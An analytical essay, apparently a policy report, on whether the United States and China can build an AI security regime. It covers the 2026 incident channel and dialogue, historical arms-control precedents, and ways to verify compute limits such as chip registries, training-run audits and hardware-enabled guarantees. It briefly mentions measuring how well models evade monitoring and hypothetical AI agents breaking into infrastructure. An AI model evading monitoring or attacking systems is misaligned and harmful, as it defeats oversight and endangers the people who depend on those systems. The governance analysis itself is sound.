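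| No great power thinks expansion is the best way to make itself secure | Joint restraint is worth more than racing alone |
| The great powers see war and the lone pursuit of security as costly | Joint racing is worth little, which lowers the threshold |

The comparison is inexact because repeated dealings can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. But it does show that the first condition achieves little by itself, since a prisoner's dilemma meets it too. So even when a government sincerely says it would like rules for AI, almost any outcome is still possible.

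### The Concert of Europe

Jervis's best example of a security regime is the Concert of Europe. Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia had been at war with France for more than twenty years when they agreed in 1815 to meet regularly to manage the peace, and they admitted France in 1818. Jervis thought the regime was strongest until 1823 and survived in a weaker form until the Crimean War. In the early years, its members often passed up chances to exploit one another's temporary weakness.

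When the Greeks revolted against the Ottoman Empire in 1821, Tsar Alexander I had religious and strategic reasons to attack on their behalf, but he held back after Austria and Britain urged him not to act alone. Conditions for such restraint were unusually good. Leaders remembered the damage a general war had done, and Napoleon's defeat had made expansion seem a poor way to gain security. They also knew one another from the peace negotiations, which gave them some basis for judging one another's aims.

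The regime weakened as Britain refused to help the others put down revolutions abroad and as memories of the war faded. In 1828, under a new tsar, Russia did go to war with the Ottomans. The political scientist Korina Kagan argued in *The Myth of the European Concert* (1997) that the great powers had followed their own interests in the Ottoman question all along. On that reading, Alexander held back because he thought a war wouldn't benefit Russia.

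The disagreement is hard to settle because restraint looks much the same from outside whatever its motive. The strongest evidence would be a state giving up an advantage it could have taken safely. This test is also useful for AI, where a government might hold back only because it has nothing to gain yet.

### Nuclear restraint between the superpowers

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the United States and the Soviet Union into cooperating, even though they had no shared victory to build on. During the crisis, the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. The following year, the two governments set up the hotline, a direct teletype link.

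The superpowers first used their hotline in a crisis in June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship by mistake, President Johnson sent aircraft to help and used the hotline to tell Moscow what they were doing, so that nobody would mistake the flights for an intervention. In 1971 the superpowers promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war. The next year their navies agreed on rules to stop their ships and aircraft from harassing one another at sea.

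The non-proliferation regime went further. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Ten years later Soviet satellites spotted what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa, and Moscow told Washington. Both governments and several others put pressure on South Africa, and no test took place. At the time the superpowers were backing opposite sides in nearby Angola.

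The United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate on proliferation partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty required little of them. It mainly restrained other states, and each superpower preferred fewer nuclear powers, whatever it thought of the other. The United States and China might likewise find it easier to keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and small states than to limit their own. But the countries denied those capabilities might object, as many states without nuclear weapons still object that the nuclear powers have not disarmed.

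Jervis doubted in 1982 that the superpowers had a security regime, because each could destroy the other and ordinary self-interest was enough to explain their caution. Joseph Nye's *Nuclear Learning and U.S.-Soviet Security Regimes* (1987) argued that they had no overall regime but had built regimes for particular problems, such as proliferation. Nye's view fits the evidence better, since mutual deterrence does not easily explain the Soviet tip about South Africa. If Nye is right, rivals can make rules about one problem without first settling their whole relationship.

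### What Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, a few days before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York. He proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks, although Beijing had long wanted to reopen them.

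Trump and Xi then agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the announcements from the White House and China's State Council, which differ slightly:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
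| Next exchange | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| The channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House says both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) refers only to AI. The dialogue covers AI in general, because Trump says "super intelligence" out of dislike for the name "artificial intelligence", and not in Katzke and Futerman's sense of AI that vastly exceeds human abilities.

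A second Chinese statement, quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), is more substantive. It says the countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that people must keep AI under human control. The Chinese commerce ministry also said the two sides had already held their first AI dialogue that month, as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Finance and trade officials led the talks on both sides, which fits that account. If the AI dialogue stays within those consultations, a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it.

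The US-China agreement does not cover the pace of AI development or the supply of chips. The White House did not define an incident, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The 1971 agreement was much more specific because both superpowers knew what a nuclear accident was. An AI incident could be anything from a stolen model to a group of agents breaking into a foreign bank, and the developer may not know for days whether a person told the agents to do it.

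In a post that Stan quotes, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, set a limit on the talks: "International dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance."

### Whether the November exchange took place

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

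Trump and Xi discussed AI, but it is unclear whether the dialogue met. Afterwards Bessent announced a different result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). In the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), Xi calls for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for lasting human control. That account doesn't mention a military agreement, the dialogue or the incident channel.

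If Bessent's version is right, the leaders went beyond the November 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, because the new promise would also cover conventional war. But it is vaguer, because a person who approves hundreds of targets an hour is "involved" in each decision without controlling it. Bessent also moved between "any" military decision and "major" ones, a difference that would matter a great deal to an air force. Without a text that both sides accept, it is hard to hold either side to the promise.

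The American rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the large disputes that remained. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Confidence-building and arms control

Lonergan argues that the September measures are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, in the hope of preventing accidental escalation. The September measures don't restrain either country's innovation or change the balance of power between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

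This is clearly the right category, and the measures are not trivial. Suppose AI agents running on Chinese servers break into an American power company, and Washington thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Beijing sent them. Suppose Beijing would send a warning 80 percent of the time if the break-in were an accident, and 10 percent of the time, as a deception, if it were an attack. A warning should reduce Washington's suspicion from 40 percent to about 8 percent, and silence should raise it to 75 percent.

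The channel can therefore make matters worse if a government fails to use it. It also works less well if the governments haven't agreed on what to report. If Beijing would report only 30 percent of accidents because it didn't think most of them qualified, a warning would reduce Washington's suspicion only to 18 percent, and Washington would learn almost nothing from silence. Agreeing on what counts as an incident would therefore improve the channel more than a faster connection would.

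A government also has to be willing to talk when relations are bad. In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. The following February, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Soviet Union had mostly treated such channels as protection for when relations were bad, but China has often made them conditional on good relations. If China does the same with the AI channel, it may be closed when the two governments need it most.

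Confidence-building measures can sometimes lead to stronger agreements. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European states, the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union agreed to give notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. In Stockholm in 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000 and accepted compulsory inspections, and a year later the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985, wanted to end the arms race. The earlier measures gave him something to build on, though they probably wouldn't have led to the later agreements under a different leader.

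### The four conditions in 2026

Washington and Beijing both want some regulation, but mostly of different things. The American government itself proposed the incident channel, but it rejects international rules on development. In Shenzhen, Trump told the other leaders that he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)). But it wants to negotiate over the chip controls, and it doesn't want foreigners examining its developers' weights. The only goals they share are avoiding accidents and keeping people in charge of weapons.

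The second condition, belief in the other side's good faith, is further from being met. Bessent told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences. Experts in each country have dismissed the other's calls for restraint as a ploy. Three meetings between the leaders in one year must have helped a little, as personal acquaintance did in the Concert. But analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected new American chip restrictions and political change in Washington to test that goodwill.

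Jervis's third condition looks furthest from being met. He was thinking of states that seek security by conquering territory, and the nearest equivalent in AI is seeking security by staying ahead, which is American policy. Bessent said that keeping the country's developers in the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Lonergan notes that China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

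Unlike a conqueror, a country can gain a lead in AI without taking anything from its rival. But China can't tell whether the United States will use its lead only for defence, even if a lead used that way would arguably threaten nobody. The two countries also cannot both be ahead, so as long as each thinks it needs to be, each will see the other's security as a danger to its own.

The evidence on the fourth condition is mixed. The Hugging Face breach in July alarmed the industry, but nothing has happened that governments would compare with the Napoleonic Wars or the Cuban crisis. AI's civilian benefits also make going it alone less burdensome than an arms build-up. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because leaders in both countries already know how destructive a nuclear war would be and don't need an AI disaster to persuade them that a machine shouldn't start one.

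Most of the conditions for a regime that limits frontier development are therefore missing, but those for a partial regime on AI in nuclear decisions are nearly met. Neither country would have to give up its lead under the partial regime, because neither gains much by letting a machine make those decisions.

### A Chinese account based on types of risk

Qi Haotian (祁昊天, 2025) of Peking University reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning in *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"). He thinks it is too simple to describe relations over AI as competitive or cooperative, since the same two countries can compete and cooperate at once. He sorts these relations by how much harm the risk involved could do and how easy that risk is to identify. A software fault that shows up in testing is easy to identify, but the effects of many systems interacting over years are not.

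| | High risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to identify** | Joint control of dangers, even between rivals: AI and nuclear weapons | Joint development: smart factories, farming |
| **Hard to identify** | Racing and confrontation: cyber warfare, autonomous weapons | Cautious separation: the energy used by computing, entertainment |

When a danger is grave and both sides can see it, even rivals who distrust each other have a reason to control it together. Qi Haotian calls this negative cooperation, because the aim is to prevent a disaster rather than to develop something jointly. But when a danger is grave and hard to see, each side suspects the other of gaining an advantage and strengthens its own position.

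States can also disagree about how serious a risk is. China and the European Union regard data protection as high-risk, while the United States has been more relaxed and relies more on industry to regulate itself. In 2020 this difference led the EU's top court to strike down an agreement on transferring personal data to the United States. The two sides needed a new agreement with stronger American safeguards before transfers under such an arrangement could resume.

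The framework explains why Washington and Beijing have managed to talk about accidents and human control but not about the race to build better models. It is less convincing as a predictor of where cooperation will occur, because Qi Haotian seems to have classified risks partly by whether governments have already cooperated on them. He lists complex military applications and decision-support systems among the risks that are hard to identify. By that standard, AI that advises a commander on a nuclear launch belongs with racing and confrontation, but he puts AI and nuclear weapons in the cell for joint control, where governments have made some progress.

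Cooperation could also produce the condition that is supposed to explain it, because governments that test models together, or at least compare their methods, will find some dangers easier to identify. Qi Haotian expects countries locked in a race to move towards joint control as the dangers become clearer. If he is right, the exchange of testing methods that Bessent promised in November could matter more than the incident channel. It would also be harder to arrange, because rivals can learn something about how to build a model from a good test of what it can do.

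### Wider efforts and what they bind

Governments other than the two leading states have tried to make their own rules with companies. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

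Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

| Effort | Who has accepted it | What they have promised |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel | The United States and China | To exchange views, and to set up a channel for incidents they have not defined |
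| Human involvement in military decisions | Trump and Xi, by Bessent's account | To keep people involved in major military decisions |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts |
| UN framework | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |

The Paris Call departs from the interstate model because companies signed it alongside governments, whereas no reactor manufacturer is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Including companies makes sense in AI, since a developer will usually learn about an incident before its government does. But the American companies signed without the US government, which regulates them and could stop them from sending a sensitive alert to Paris, much as it cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June.

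The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which France launched in 2018, is a precedent that companies and governments also signed together. The United States stayed out at first but joined in 2021, after a change of president, so an absence in 2026 need not be permanent. The text was not binding, however, so joining required little of the United States, and cyber attacks continued.

Guterres's proposal is more ambitious and faces the opposite difficulty. A framework for every country would include the two that matter most, but both can refuse it, and the American government has already said it rejects global governance of AI. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading. By Jervis's first condition, the proposal will fail unless the great powers want it, even if many smaller states support it.

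### Many institutions instead of one regime

Some scholars expect AI to be governed by a regime complex, and think it is a mistake to look for a single regime. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines a regime complex as "a collage of overlapping multilateral arrangements". No institution in it has authority over the others. Climate policy works this way, with separate bodies for assessing the science, negotiating treaties and paying for clean energy.

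The Carnegie paper identifies four jobs for such a complex in AI: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing the benefits with poorer countries and protecting collective security. A different group of countries could take on each job, starting with non-binding agreements instead of waiting years for a treaty. For example, every country might take part in scientific assessment, while the few countries that have the most advanced models might be the first to agree on rules for them.

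But overlapping bodies can also duplicate work and leave gaps that nobody is responsible for. They let a state that dislikes the rules in one forum move to another or found a new one. The United States is already doing something like this with Pax Silica, and China with its AI cooperation organisation. The paper treats cyberspace as a warning of how far governance can fragment when the major powers disagree.

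Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, is more optimistic. His team at Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including NATO, the African Union and the G20. They expected the bodies to divide along geopolitical lines but found them converging on similar priorities, such as data protection, accountability for automated decisions and the use of AI in health care.

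The bodies pursue these priorities in different ways. To make AI decisions accountable, the Pacific economies in APEC require officials to approve how a system is used. The Southeast Asian countries in ASEAN want people to know when AI affects a decision about them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. Turbov argues that such rules can work together if governments look for equivalent protection instead of identical wording. He also thinks such agreement will outlast changes of government, because it comes from shared problems rather than a bargain that one side can abandon.

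This is plausible for the subjects the documents cover. A hospital in Ghana and one in Thailand face similar problems, and neither country loses if the other solves them. But in Jervis's terms these are not security problems, because a state that follows the rules while others break them is not in much danger. On security, the fourth job on Carnegie's list, a regime complex has the same weakness as a single regime. If the United States and China don't want restraint, they will remain free to race, however many institutions other countries build.

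The smaller bodies may still affect what the two great powers can do later. When the superpowers wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, they could rely on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was founded in 1957 and already had inspectors. Washington and Beijing may one day decide that racing is too dangerous, and they will save time if other countries have already agreed on what counts as an incident and how to test a model.

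## Whether promises about AI can be checked

If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit AI, each would want proof that the other was keeping its word. In a trust dilemma, good evidence can replace trust, because a state that can see its rival holding back has no reason to race. Yet states seldom agree to let rivals monitor them closely, even when both would gain from the deal.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain the rarity of arms control by what inspectors learn beyond whether the other side is complying. An inspector who searches a military base for banned missiles also learns how soldiers guard the base and what else they keep there. An agreement therefore has to meet a transparency requirement, which is that monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating. It also has to meet a security requirement, which is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the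 inspecting side would rather attack or arm than keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected side can safely allow, no deal is possible.

In their model, one state can secretly try to arm. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discount on later payoffs, a deal can deter cheating if

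[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − *k*

Here S is what the two states together save by having a deal, and G is how much better off a cheating state is with the new weapons than under punishment. Suppose S is 10, G is 60, *k* is 1 and λ is 10 percent. Then τ must be at least 44 percent. If the inspected state can safely allow τ to be as high as 60 percent, a deal is possible. If cheating becomes easier, so that λ rises to 15 percent and nothing else changes, τ must be at least 76 percent and a deal is no longer possible.

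Coe and Vaynman conclude from the model that a deal would always be possible if inspections had no side effects. However tempting it was to cheat, a state could open itself to inspection until cheating was hopeless.

Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, and Britain resisted them because they would have exposed the weakness of its own forces. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without permission. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons each could monitor alone. Coe and Vaynman also apply the theory to Iraq, which obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even after suspending its weapons programmes, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. This case is less clear because Saddam also wanted Iran to keep fearing his weapons.

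### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, later asked why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They use two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When this is hard, inspectors have to look more closely. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When a technology is everywhere, inspectors will come across many secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies in this way:

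| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles to a deal | Warships: deals that rely on each side's own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections that states can tolerate | Satellites from the 1970s, drones, cyber weapons: almost no deals |

A technology can move from one cell to another. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union launched its satellites and its missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. The Americans wanted inspectors to tell them apart, but the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads, so the Americans could drop their demand for inspectors.

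Civilian and military spacecraft became harder to tell apart, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets wanted it to cover the Space Shuttle. The Biological Weapons Convention is the one notable agreement on the kind of technology that is hardest to control, but it still has no standing system of verification, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*.

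### Where AI belongs

Vaynman and Volpe place AI among the technologies for which promises are hardest to check. They argue that a military model can look just like a civilian one unless inspectors study its inner workings, and that governments will refuse to allow this because so many other systems will depend on the models. Katzke and Futerman say nearly the opposite about a project to build superintelligence, which they consider separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI.

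The two teams are classifying different things, one a whole technology and the other a single enormous project. But events have weakened the second claim since Katzke and Futerman made it in 2024. The developers closest to superintelligence are companies that sell their models to the public, so an inspector would have trouble telling the early stages of a superintelligence project from the training of a commercial model, such as the next version of Claude.

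An agreement can avoid part of the problem by covering civilian and military work alike. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids every nuclear explosion, even one meant to dig a canal, because a peaceful explosion could double as a weapons test. Under a similar limit on all large AI training runs, inspectors would need to determine a run's size but not whether its purpose was military or civilian. Such a limit would sacrifice much more civilian benefit than the test ban did, since the world lost little by giving up peaceful nuclear explosions.

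This approach does not address integration, because one cluster of chips may serve a company's customers, an intelligence agency and an army. Daley therefore places frontier computing between missile silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer or a biological weapon. That seems the best placement for an agreement based on compute, but Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism is still justified for an agreement on how armies use AI.

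One proposal is that states could regulate behaviour in such cases, for example by promising not to attack certain targets. A victim would notice a violation, but only after the damage was done. The incident channel between the United States and China also deals with events after they happen, and it has no verification.

### Chips and data centres

The simplest thing to check is where the chips are. Large data centres need a lot of power and cooling, and satellites can photograph them. Belfield proposes a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique number and records each change of owner, with random audits to confirm that the chips are where they should be.

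A registry would show roughly how much compute a country has. Daley says close monitoring could also show how fast the country could mobilise that compute in a crisis and which sites do national security work. A registry can't show what the chips are computing, and it misses any chips that smugglers or a secret factory have hidden.

A chip registry is the most mature of the methods available in 2026. Satellites and sales records already exist, and American export controls give suppliers a reason to find out where their chips end up, although the suspected smuggling to China suggests they can miss a lot. China, the country that most worries Washington, also makes some of its own chips, so the registry would be least reliable there unless the government let inspectors into the factories.

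### Large training runs

Daley examines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Data centres would keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if the two didn't match. Neither country would have to slow down, but each would get some warning of what the other was building.

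Auditors might not need to see what a chip is computing. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the model.

A developer could try to hide a large training run by splitting it among several companies or countries. Even accurate records would reveal some sensitive information. A series of reports might show how often a developer runs experiments, and a rival could combine them with data on power use and hiring to estimate when the next model is due. AI makes this worse, since a system good at spotting forbidden runs is also good at working out secrets from harmless-looking data. A government can't know what a rival will be able to infer from the same records in five years.

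Daley proposes that the inspected side should be able to check exactly what the inspectors collect and keep. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. No one yet knows whether this would work for a whole agreement, against a hostile state.

Work on auditing companies is more detailed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their compute. Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) describes how outsiders could verify such a report. Each company would log every job with the chip time it used, and auditors would look for gaps. In the paper's example, a company agrees to slow down and cuts the share of its compute used to make models more capable from 66 to 20 percent.

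Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too easy to cheat, but they estimate that extra measures could limit the error in their proposed system to about 6 percent. An error of that size would hardly matter for judging a company's priorities, but for a company with a million chips it amounts to 60,000 chips, enough for a very large training run.

### Tests of finished models

Chips and training runs matter because of what the resulting models can do, and evaluators can test that directly, for example by measuring how well a model breaks into computer networks. But they can test only the models they receive, so a government could hand over its second-best model without any test revealing that a better one exists. Testing also comes late, because someone may have stolen a copy of the model by the time it is finished.

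Companies and outside evaluators have a good deal of practice at such checks, but evaluators can be limited in what they can tell anyone else. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave the evaluator METR extensive access to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The agreement let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

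Here, Coe and Vaynman's trade-off arises between a company and evaluators it had invited in. Anthropic's reason is fair, but everyone else has to trust METR's account of what the evidence showed. The United States and China have no evaluator that both would believe, and they would have greater secrets to protect.

### Chips that certify their own use

Engineers could also build the monitoring into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss what they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees in *Part III* of a study for ARIA, a British research agency. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. The processor could certify that a training run had stayed within a limit without revealing the model or the data. It could also block work that broke the rules.

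A state would need to be sure that its rival had not hidden a weakness in the processor's design. People have long suspected the American National Security Agency of weakening two encryption standards in this way. The rivals could design the processor together and justify each choice. If they trusted each other too little to do so, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from perhaps 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent. The enclosure is harder to verify, because engineers can prove some software correct but have no comparable way to prove that an enclosure will resist tampering.

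Inspectors would also have to catch faulty or sabotaged devices. If they examine one finished device in every thousand and 1,000 devices are compromised, they have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 100 are compromised, the chance is less than 10 percent. Random checks therefore protect well against a secret data centre, which would need many compromised devices, but poorly against theft of a model, for which a spy may need only one.

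Commercial chips already contain security processors, but Aarne and Petrie think most existing designs are not secure enough for use between rival states. An interim version could be ready fairly quickly, but one that rivals would trust when the stakes are high would take longer. This hardware would reveal nothing about chips that lack it, including those already in use.

### How better algorithms loosen a limit on compute

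All these methods except model testing measure compute, and developers keep finding ways to do more with less of it. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or steps of arithmetic. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

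Regulators have often used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations to decide which models need extra scrutiny. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face breach outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>.

That would help for a little over a year. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. If a treaty caps training runs at C operations, after *t* years a run at the cap achieves what would have taken C × 6<sup>*t*</sup> operations when the treaty was signed. The table starts from a cap of 10<sup>26</sup>. It assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

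| Years after the treaty | What a run at the cap is worth in original operations | H100s needed to match the original cap in 100 days | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 1 | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4,800 | 7 megawatts |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 800 | 1 megawatt |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 130 | 0.2 megawatts |

The cap becomes ten times looser in about 15 months. To keep it equally strict, the parties would have to halve it every four to five months. Cheating also becomes easier to hide. A site that draws 40 megawatts is hard to hide, but after two years the same job takes about 800 chips, roughly the number that the American remote-access rule treats as significant.

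The figures in the last two columns probably fall too fast. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so a small secret project would not get the full benefit. This is less reassuring about a run at the cap, which is large enough to use them. If efficiency rose only threefold a year, then after about two years a run at the cap could match one that needs ten times as much compute today.

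In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. The disclosure covers most of the year's models, but not necessarily the strongest. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Those numbers are guesses, but the reasoning supports a limited conclusion, that a compute limit can still catch the largest projects for a while.

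How long that lasts depends on whether progress is speeding up, and the evidence is hard to interpret. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, all tested on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, or seven times as fast.

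Loss also falls when developers use more compute, so it is not a direct measure of better algorithms. According to Radar Digital, scores on tests of what the models can do have not sped up to the same degree. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and could apply two years of research at once when it solved the problem. If so, the jump is partly a one-off. Even then, a treaty cap that assumed steady progress from 2022 to 2025 would have been badly out of date within months.

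### Limits on something other than a training run

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on loss. A more efficient developer would reach such a limit sooner, so better algorithms would not loosen it in the same way. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and carry out tasks. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A developer that had reached its limit on loss could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might make models harder to align.

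Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with measures of how well those models can evade monitoring and how much AI development they do themselves. These are closer to what people fear, but checking them requires access to a developer's most valuable secrets, the kind of evidence that Anthropic would not let METR publish.

Another option is to limit the compute used for research, since developers need chips to test new ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. In this model, if a developer cut the research share of its compute from 66 to 20 percent, as in Dean and Larsen's example, and kept its labour and total compute unchanged, its progress would slow to about 58 percent of its former rate. If every developer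 did this, efficiency would rise just under threefold a year instead of sixfold, and a cap would become ten times looser in about 26 months instead of 15.

That is a gain, but it only postpones the problem. It also replaces a fairly simple question, how large a training run was, with a harder one, what each experiment was for.

### Whether hardware could enforce an agreement

Supporters of hardware-enabled guarantees answer much of this by pointing out that a processor can block a forbidden run. Under an agreement that relies on observation, the other side may discover the run only after the developer has finished and copied the model. Blocking runs lowers what Coe and Vaynman call λ, the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds. If λ in the earlier example falls from 10 to 5 percent, the required chance of detection falls from 44 to 16 percent, and inspections can be much less intrusive.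 Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements of this kind could be stable under reasonable assumptions.

Building enforcement into processors makes the transparency requirement easier to meet but the security requirement harder, because a processor that can stop forbidden work might also be able to stop permitted work. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism could let one bloc restrict the other's chips. If a country's army and banks ran on those chips, its rival would have a target far more valuable than anything an inspector could see. After the cutoff of Anthropic's models in June, even American allies might hesitate to accept such chips.

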